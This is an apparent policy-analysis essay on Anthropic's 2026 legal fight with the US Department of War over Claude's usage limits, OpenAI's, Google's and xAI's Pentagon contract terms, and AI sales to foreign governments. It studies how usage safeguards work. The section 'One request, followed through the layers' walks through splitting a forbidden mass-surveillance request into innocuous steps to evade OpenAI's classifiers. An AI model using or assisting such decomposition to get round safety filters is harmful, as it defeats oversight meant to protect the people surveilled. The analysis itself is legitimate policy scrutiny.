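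On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers had written that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Both sides thus ended up agreeing that Anthropic could not shut Claude off, so the department had punished Anthropic for a power over its operations that the company never had.

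### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin provisionally blocked the penalties on 26 March and ruled against the government on nearly every claim in August. She held that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department praised it and raised its security clearance. Officials began to raise supply chain risk only after the dispute became public, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his announcement.

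The government had to show that it would have taken the same action if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. Lin found that it had not shown this. In one filing, the government's lawyers said the department worried that Anthropic might tamper with the model regardless of the rights the contract gave the department. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the contract would not have protected the company from the government's action.

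Lin also found that the government had labeled Anthropic a risk without giving it a chance to respond, although the company could easily have corrected the mistake about backdoors. She held that the 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might commit covert sabotage, which does not describe a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He gave Congress no discussion of milder measures. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the risk assessment, although the department's rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

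She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. More important for leverage, she noted several times that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for refusing, but it gave the company no right to have its two prohibitions in a contract.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

On 8 April the appeals judges declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while they considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against courts controlling the military's AI supply during a war. According to MeriTalk, the order left contractors unable to use Claude on defence contracts. Lin's injunction still protected Anthropic's business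 with the rest of the government.

On 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected Anthropic's challenge. Their argument rests on the wording of the 2018 law, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile acts, so "manipulate" must also imply bad intent. The judges used dictionary definitions, reading "manipulate" as arranging or controlling something skilfully and "deny" as declining to allow something.

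Under those definitions, the ordinary training of a language model can qualify. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles it calls a constitution and disables some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological weapons, so Claude declines certain requests by design. The D.C. Circuit treated Claude's past refusals of government requests as support for the exclusion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade group, quotes the majority's view that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

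The judges had voiced some of this reasoning at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas calling the model "still unpredictable" and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to every large language model, and in the California case the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Other AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so by the same reasoning the department could exclude almost any of them. A defender of the ruling could reply that the secretary must also determine that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. That would be more reassuring if courts reviewed such determinations strictly, but this court deferred heavily.

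*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the best practical argument for the department. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief on the government's side. He accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". But he argues that a military that builds its work around a model needs to know that the model's maker will not hold back lawful uses, and he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty about this. That is a sound reason to choose another supplier. It is a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, although a contractor's use could create the same uncertainty about a weapon or a database.

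Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" on Anthropic's part, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her reading, Congress aimed the 2018 law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, not at suppliers that state their terms openly. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor is certain to count as a manipulator if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department thinks unreasonable.

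Henderson's objection points to an odd feature of the ruling. Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy, and the refusals Lin describes came from the commercial version of Claude at a public health agency, not from Claude Gov. A company that builds its limits into the model has more control over use on a closed network than one that relies on written promises, but it also gives the department a stronger case for excluding it.

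### Where the two courts disagree

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 law, about sabotage by "an adversary" | 2018 law, about manipulation by "any person" |
| Government actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the 2010-law designation | Excluding Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Does Anthropic's conduct fit the law? | No, because it acted openly | Yes, whatever its motive |
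| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no notice beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |

The first three rows don't strictly conflict, since the judges applied different laws to different acts. The courts do conflict over motive, because both looked at the same weeks of negotiation. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. The majority reasoned that the department had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The department also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI in January, and acted only after he refused its terms. Lin saw the same two years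 without a dispute as proof that the restrictions themselves had never bothered anybody.

The sequence of events supports the majority's view of what triggered the exclusion. On 24 February Hegseth offered to leave Anthropic alone if it accepted the clause, so accepting it would very probably have prevented the exclusion, whatever the lawyers wrote afterwards. But the refusal explains only the removal of Claude from military systems, not a ban covering agencies with no military role or a boycott by every company that works for the Pentagon. Lin's explanation, that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, fits those measures much better. Henderson never reached the question of speech, because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion.

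On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates points to a narrower purpose. Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and the majority's deference on wartime decisions may appeal to judges who would not defer elsewhere. Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the exclusion will stay in force unless the judges suspend it, which the panel refused to do in April.

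### How quickly the department replaced Claude

On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates the order to 6 March and adds that the offices were to remove the products "as soon as practical".

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Staff who use a chatbot to summarise documents can switch to another in an afternoon, though they may like it less.

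The military needed longer than the full period to stop using Claude. On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael said that the department had moved about 90 percent of the way off it. The BBC and other outlets reported that Claude was still in use until about October. Michael had reason to make the move look easy. His percentage could be a share of users, programs or contracts, which would mean quite different things, and it doesn't show whether the replacements do the work equally well.

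Even so, these dates are the best available measure of how long a government stays dependent on an AI model. The earlier figure for the total loss in the inequality was 40. If s, the share recovered elsewhere, equals the share of work moved, the department's loss from losing Claude overnight would have been about 40 in early March, when s was near zero, and 4 by 10 September, when s was 0.9. The last tenth of the work was probably the hardest to move, so the true September figure may be higher, but Anthropic's power to hurt the department had mostly gone within about six months.

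Anthropic did not try to use that power while it lasted. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Anthropic never threatened to cut off supply. The government ended the supply after Anthropic declined to widen the terms. Withdrawing Claude at once would have left soldiers without a working tool during a war and confirmed what Michael had written about the company. Washington had a similar difficulty with Israel's missile defences.

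### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The D.C. Circuit noted in April that the department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024. The details come mostly from the press. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also reported that commanders used Claude in the first strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. According to Fox News, the Pentagon has confirmed only that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran war and that humans make the final decisions.

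One operation became part of the legal case, though neither court named it. Michael told Lin's court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor that supports the military. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, that the operation was legal, or that it was right. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company had no objection.

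The D.C. Circuit's majority nevertheless counted the episode against Anthropic, saying that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from the operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform. This is a discouraging precedent for suppliers that cannot see how a government uses their product and have to ask. Here, one remark to a vendor helped justify excluding Anthropic, and employees at other companies will probably be slower to raise such questions.

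If the press reports are right, Claude remained in use in both operations through the worst of the dispute. As reported, neither operation clearly involved fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans, so Anthropic's two prohibitions did not apply. The dispute was about what the department might do later and had no visible effect on its activities at the time.

### Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its new Mythos model for defending computer systems. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later extended access to government partners. Anthropic paid for the work. On 17 April, Amodei met White House officials, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive". News reports from around then said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies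 to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

The National Security Agency belongs to the Department of War, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk a month earlier. Lin pointed to the contradiction, and the government submitted no evidence to explain it.

Mythos is the clearest sign that Anthropic still had something the government wanted. Officials who have found replacements for last year's Claude may still want a model that finds security flaws better than anything they have. Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic made access depend on the two prohibitions, or that the department softened its terms in return. Offering Mythos for free was closer to an inducement than a condition. It may have helped relations with the White House, but the department kept defending the exclusion in court and won in September.

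### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept the two limits, having said that dropping them would contradict its founding purpose. If the department ever uses a language model for mass surveillance of Americans, it will have to do so without Anthropic's agreement. The company also won a ruling that the government may not blacklist a supplier across every agency for criticising it. Anthropic suffered less than it had feared, at least at first. The government's lawyers cited press reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing, but Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was blocking most of the penalties by then.

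Any change in what the department does is much harder to find. The prohibited uses were hypothetical, and the department denied wanting them. Hegseth could turn to Anthropic's rivals, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal may have made officials more careful about surveillance, or made journalists and members of Congress watch them more closely, but evidence for that would have to come from inside the government.

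The nearest thing to a concession is Michael's email of 4 March. He was apparently close to signing an agreement with a company he had called a national security threat two days earlier, which suggests that the department found Claude harder to replace than Hegseth had implied. A settlement might have kept some form of the two limits, but the drafts are unpublished, and it is just as possible that Anthropic was giving way.

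The department got most of what it asked for. Anthropic's position has not left it bound to keep a contractual promise to any AI supplier, and other companies have seen what can happen to a supplier that refuses. CCIA warns that the September ruling weakens suppliers' freedom to set commercial terms, which the department might regard as a benefit. But the department also went through months of migration in wartime, suffered a defeat in California and lost a model that its own secretary had praised.

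If officials really had no interest in either use, keeping the promise would have been almost no burden, so we need to explain why they went to such lengths to escape it. One explanation is that the denials were false or might not hold in future. Another is that officials objected in principle to any supplier limiting a lawful military operation, and feared that one exception would lead to more. Hegseth's talk of a "veto" fits the second explanation, as does his January memorandum, which applied to every AI supplier. Under that explanation, G in the inequality would be large even if the gain from the forbidden uses was close to zero, because it would include the value of refusing limits from any supplier.

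Critics who think that supplying governments mostly makes companies complicit can also point to this case. The military used Claude for about two years under rules that Anthropic could not enforce, and kept using it for months after the government officially declared the company a danger to the country. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it got two prohibitions into the terms for most of that time and accepted a heavy risk to keep them. Both descriptions are accurate. Whether a company should have such a veto is a separate question.

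## OpenAI, Google and xAI at the Pentagon: limits built into the deployment

Anthropic could not enforce its limits on military use because they existed only on paper. OpenAI says it avoided this problem. It signed an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's.

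OpenAI's three red lines bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. It argued that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies, and said it would instead protect its red lines by keeping the model in the cloud, running its own filters, placing security-cleared staff with the customer, and writing limits into the contract.

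This argument has some merit, because a filter can stop a request even when an official ignores the usage policy. A company that can block a forbidden use doesn't need to threaten anyone, so most of the inequality stops mattering. But this only works if the filter recognises the request and the government leaves the filter in place.

### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI's models run on cloud servers in the department's classified network, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one on board a drone. OpenAI says this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on the device itself. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who considers today's models too large and too slow for drones anyway.

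But a weapon doesn't have to carry the model that picks its target. A model in a data centre could choose a target from drone footage and send the coordinates to a missile with much simpler software. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making, though they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. Jamming would make relying on a remote model impractical for a drone in a dogfight, but not for a strike that commanders plan over several hours.

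For surveillance, the cloud rule matters only because it keeps the model where OpenAI can update it and put filters around it. The arrangement falls between cloud hosting and a closed network, since the model is on a government network but OpenAI says it can still check there for violations of its red lines. Anthropic had no such access to Claude Gov. OpenAI has not explained who receives alerts from its filters, or whether managers without security clearances would ever hear of them.

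The department also uses OpenAI's models for unclassified work. On 31 August it added ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, which by then had 1.7 million users, according to MeriTalk (2026). An official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said the Defense Information Systems Agency built the environment while the National Security Agency (NSA) looked for ways to break into it. When a company's filters run on its customer's infrastructure, the company needs the customer's cooperation to keep them running.

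### Filters that OpenAI controls

OpenAI calls its filters and related protections a safety stack. They include classifiers, separate programs that score a request or an answer and can flag or block it. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack and will not supply models with the guardrails off. Of the four layers, only this one could stop a forbidden use while it is happening.

Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law, agrees in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, but asks which contract term would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use. The published contract language lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI has not published the clause that gives it control of the filters.

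In a January memorandum, Hegseth told department officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering filters as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar rule against models that refuse work because of a supplier's own policies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that account, OpenAI can keep its filters only while the department depends on the company, so it still needs the leverage that the filters were supposed to make unnecessary.

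They also carry a legal risk that OpenAI could not have known about in February. Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a filter that blocks lawful requests could give the department grounds to exclude OpenAI as well.

### Cleared staff on site

OpenAI promised to send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract files that a news site obtained by suing the government. The version of OpenAI's contract dated 27 February allows its engineers to help government staff install and use the system in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

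An engineer in a command centre will learn far more about how officers use a model than Anthropic could from its offices. But Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and no published term lets an engineer halt a task. Engineers also need the customer's permission to be there, and they would find it awkward to accuse the unit they are helping.

### What the clauses add

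Most of the language that OpenAI published on 28 February repeats rules that already bound the department. The additions of 2 March go further.

| Published term | Rule that already applied | What the term adds |
|---|---|---|
| Use for all lawful purposes | The law | Nothing; this is the permission |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons | A breach of the policy also becomes a breach of contract |
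| No other high-stakes decisions that require human approval | The same law and policy | The same |
| Intelligence work must follow surveillance law and have a foreign intelligence purpose | That law, and existing directives | Very little |
| No domestic law enforcement beyond what the law permits | The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing | Very little |
| No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data (2 March) | None clearly forbids analysing purchased data | A real limit, depending on how one reads "surveillance" |
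| No use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement (2 March) | None | A real limit on who may use the system |

The weapons clause is much narrower than the red line it is meant to enforce. OpenAI's red line forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", so if the department decides that a particular weapon meets it, the clause doesn't prevent its use. The March additions did not change this clause.

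The department can also rewrite its own policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the published text, however, only the directive has a date, and that date appears in a sentence about testing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that contract law doesn't usually fix the meaning of "lawful" at the date of signing. Another clause in the contract might settle this, but OpenAI has released only excerpts.

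The surveillance language changed because the first version covered "private information", which, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out, left out location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy such data and that analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal AI surveillance, according to TechRadar.

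After employees and customers protested, Altman asked Emil Michael to rework the contract, and the two sides announced new wording on 2 March. This is good evidence that a supplier can shape terms when the customer needs it. A week earlier, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had reopened talks with OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency" because it might lose Claude. But the Pentagon may have given up little. One of its officials told Axios that the added language proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

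The new clause bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) explains that the word "intentionally" matters because the military usually treats records of Americans in the bulk data it buys as incidental. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent were American, the military got the movements of 980,000 Americans, arguably without intending to watch any of them.

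"Surveillance" is just as ambiguous. Laperruque writes that the government has long used the word only for collecting data, which excludes searching records it already holds. The clause does mention the "use" of purchased data, which helps OpenAI's case. But it opens with "consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman reads this as leaving the government to interpret the limit. That would explain why the department accepted limits from OpenAI that looked the same as those it had refused from Anthropic.

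The exclusion of intelligence agencies is simpler to check, though other units could run searches for them. Laperruque asks how the exclusion would work in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff. Poulson reports that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. The contract doesn't violate the exclusion because Cyber Command is a military command, but Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA.

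### One request, followed through the layers

Suppose an analyst at a military command has a file of phone locations bought from a broker. The analyst asks OpenAI's model to find every phone that visited three mosques in Ohio, work out where each owner sleeps, and rank the owners by how often they travel abroad.

The cloud rule doesn't affect this request, because analysts work in the cloud anyway. The filter is more likely to stop it. A classifier would probably flag such a blunt request, and the model itself might refuse. But the analyst could split the work into separate requests to clean up the file, group the points by device, and find where each device spends the night. Each step is ordinary data work, and a list of device numbers doesn't reveal who is American. The analyst could also ask the model to write a program and then run it on another computer, so the data would never reach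 OpenAI's servers.

The volume of requests makes filtering harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials send a million requests a day and 100 of them are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand would flag about 1,090 requests a day, about 1,000 of them legitimate. If OpenAI blocks them all, it disrupts legitimate work and gives the department a good reason to complain. If it sends them to reviewers instead, it needs people with clearances to find the one in twelve that is forbidden, and by then the official who sent it may already have the answer.

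An OpenAI engineer might notice, but only if they work with that team and ask where the file came from. The analyst could reply that a Pentagon lawyer has approved the work because its purpose is to find foreign threats. The engineer could take this to OpenAI's cleared safety researchers, who could tighten the filter. The analyst's superiors could end the project, but in this example they may be the ones who ordered it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also doubts that the Pentagon can always get the data it would need to monitor suppliers' proprietary systems itself.

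Proving a breach afterwards would be harder still. OpenAI would have to show that the analysis took place, that the analyst meant to track Americans, and that searching purchased data counts as surveillance. Much of the evidence would be classified, so the company could not give it to the press the way the Guardian's sources did with evidence about Unit 8200.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI companies are "other transactions", agreements whose terms the two sides negotiate, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Tillipman adds that the usual law on contract disputes doesn't cover them. Under whatever procedure OpenAI negotiated, a ruling would probably come months or years after the analyst had finished. Tillipman also cites a *Washington Post* report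 that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

OpenAI's layers would therefore stop some careless requests and would probably deter an analyst acting without permission, which is more than Anthropic's usage policy could do. The layers offer much less protection against a programme that senior officials want and their lawyers have approved, the case that worried Anthropic.

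### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 heavily redacted pages about the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that P00003, an update to OpenAI's contract, defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

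OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this language in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final agreement doesn't include it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing marked this one as a draft. OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 in a separate document signed on 6 February. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the signed version was the one with the phrase, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard this. The lawyer eventually said that the version with the phrase was not final. The government promised to provide the correct version but didn't say when.

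It is plausible that the document was a draft, since agencies do release the wrong file. But the 27 February contract has a section under the same heading, on testing and refining Mission Models, and the government redacted all of its text. Releasing that section would probably settle the question. Either way, the document is good evidence that the department asked for models that rarely refuse. If OpenAI's account is right, the company also got terms changed here, as it did with the March additions.

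The phrase may also be less alarming than it sounds. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes, and an army can't plan operations with a model that refuses to discuss them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean a model trained to refuse less but still used with filters, which would then have to catch everything the model no longer refused.

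The files also describe ways for companies to influence the Pentagon without refusing anything. All four companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, give briefings, run simulated exercises with officials and forecast the risks of future models. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. A company that brought officials to share its worries this way would have something like the hegemonic power Krause described. Khlaaf objects that companies judging the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. The published files don't show that any of this advice changed a military plan.

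### Google's and xAI's terms

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified systems in February, before OpenAI did. It has published no contract language, and no reported term limits surveillance or weapons.

Google extended its contract to classified networks in late April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, the military may use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

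| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Forbidden if "intentional" | "Should not" happen | No published limit |
| Autonomous weapons | Limited where policy already requires human control; no edge devices | "Should not" happen without appropriate oversight | No published limit |
| Control of filters | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must adjust them on request | Not published |
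| Source of the information | Excerpts from OpenAI and redacted files | Press reports of the contract | A defence official |

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that blocked something lawful. OpenAI's published terms contain no such duty, though he cautioned that less is known about OpenAI's contract than about Google's. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson told Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026) that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

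The 27 February version of OpenAI's contract has a section called "System Oversight", also fully redacted. The Intercept found no such section in Google's or xAI's files. Its absence is weak evidence that Google and xAI accepted less oversight, because the government has not yet released their classified agreements.

In May the department announced classified agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that the announced standard was "lawful operational use". Some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts, according to the Miami Herald. Reflection makes open models, which the department could run without the company's help.

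The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had said in April that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority. With several suppliers on the same network, s in the inequality is high from the start, and a threat by any one of them does the department little harm. The department needed OpenAI most in late February and early March, when OpenAI got its March additions. The company would be in a weaker position if it asked for a stricter weapons clause now.

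### What leaving Project Maven changed

In 2018 Google was working with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work, which has grown into a $13 billion programme with its own place in the defence budget. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that Palantir's Maven system, running Anthropic's Claude, proposed targets in the Iran campaign. Google's departure may have delayed Maven, since Palantir had to take over unfinished work, but it did not prevent this outcome.

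The refusal had a larger effect on Google, which became wary of defence work for several years. That kept its engineers out of projects they objected to, which may be all that many of them wanted. But Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025, and its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil that December. A company that stays out has little say over how the work develops, and its management can decide to return at any time.

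Google employees also lost much of their power to repeat the 2018 protest. About 600 had signed the letter against the 2026 deal when it reached Google's chief executive, and the total later rose to about 1,000. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had made staff more cautious. The letter's signers also warned that classified work could cause harm without their knowledge, whereas in 2018 employees at least knew what the project was for.

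Google did turn down one military project this year. On 11 February it left a $100 million contest to build software that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an ethics review. The contest continued without Google. A team led by the defence company Applied Intuition is using OpenAI's models, in a role that OpenAI says fits its policies, and xAI was also due to compete.

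### Limits that stopped a military use

No limit set by OpenAI, Google or xAI is publicly known to have stopped the American military from doing something it wanted to do. Claude refused some government requests, but the documented examples come from a civilian health agency.

The clearest case of a company's decision stopping a military operation is Musk's refusal in 2022 to provide Starlink coverage for Ukraine's attack on the Russian fleet at Crimea. SpaceX ran the service itself, Ukraine had no substitute, and the customer was a foreign government with no power to punish an American company. OpenAI may have some of SpaceX's technical control over its product, but the Pentagon has other suppliers and can punish OpenAI.

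Filters could have blocked forbidden requests on classified networks without anyone outside knowing. Companies may not know much about how their tools are used there either. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI claims to have better information, and a spokesman told The Intercept that its tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. OpenAI could support that claim by publishing how many requests its filters have blocked on the classified network and how often the department has asked it to loosen them.

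## AI companies selling to foreign governments

A foreign government has fewer ways than the Pentagon to punish an American AI company. It cannot bar the company from American defence contracts or use American law to force it to keep supplying its models, and very few countries have their own frontier model to use instead. A company should therefore have more leverage abroad than at home, as SpaceX did when Musk refused to support Ukraine's attack on the Russian fleet at Crimea. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a hard case because it buys OpenAI's models, hosts its data centres and may soon own more of its shares.

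### What OpenAI and others supply

In coordination with the US government, OpenAI (2025) offered to help other governments build data centres in their own countries and to provide them with customised versions of ChatGPT, under a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate, the American data centre project that OpenAI runs with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

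The UAE signed first. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which will draw roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Emirati investment in the American sites. According to Converge Digest, the Emirati AI group G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the systems. OpenAI's announcement does not specify who owns the chips. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete.

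OpenAI's arrangement with the UAE resembles a cloud-hosted deployment inside the customer's borders, because American companies run the machines. OpenAI could probably see and stop a forbidden use if its contract allowed that, but the contract isn't public. A customer as sought-after as the UAE could also demand a ban on suspending service, like the one reported in Israel's Nimbus contract.

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed four more agreements in Abu Dhabi. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that one helps officials check permit applications against the rules, starting with food imports. Another brings OpenAI's models to government bodies, businesses and schools for five years through Inception42, a G42 subsidiary. These uses are mundane, so an absence of misuse would be weak evidence that OpenAI has leverage over how the government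 uses its models.

OpenAI's other government customers are mostly smaller. It is piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students, and Developments Today's *OpenAI is making schools a government-scale AI market* lists Kazakhstan, Jordan and Singapore in the same education programme. Countries like these have less money to spend than the UAE, so they have less leverage over OpenAI. But OpenAI's leverage over them is also limited, because schools could replace a chatbot fairly easily.

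Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in its customer G42 in April 2024, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The investment gives Microsoft an owner's interest in how G42 behaves, but it also means Microsoft could lose money if the two fall out. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain is buying chips as well as services. It plans more than six gigawatts of data center capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), and in 2025 it announced the purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips. Selling a chip outright is more like selling a bomb than a service, because the maker does not see what the buyer runs on it.

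| Arrangement | Who provides or runs the hardware | Where the model runs | Published limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI's general red lines |
| Abu Dhabi permit checks | Owner not named | Data centres in the UAE, through OpenAI's own service | The same, and officials make the final decisions |
| Consumer ChatGPT in the UAE | OpenAI runs the service | Not stated | The same, plus promises about balance and disclosure |
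| Humain | Humain, with American chips | Saudi Arabia | Depends on the model; selling chips sets no usage policy |

### What the published limits cover

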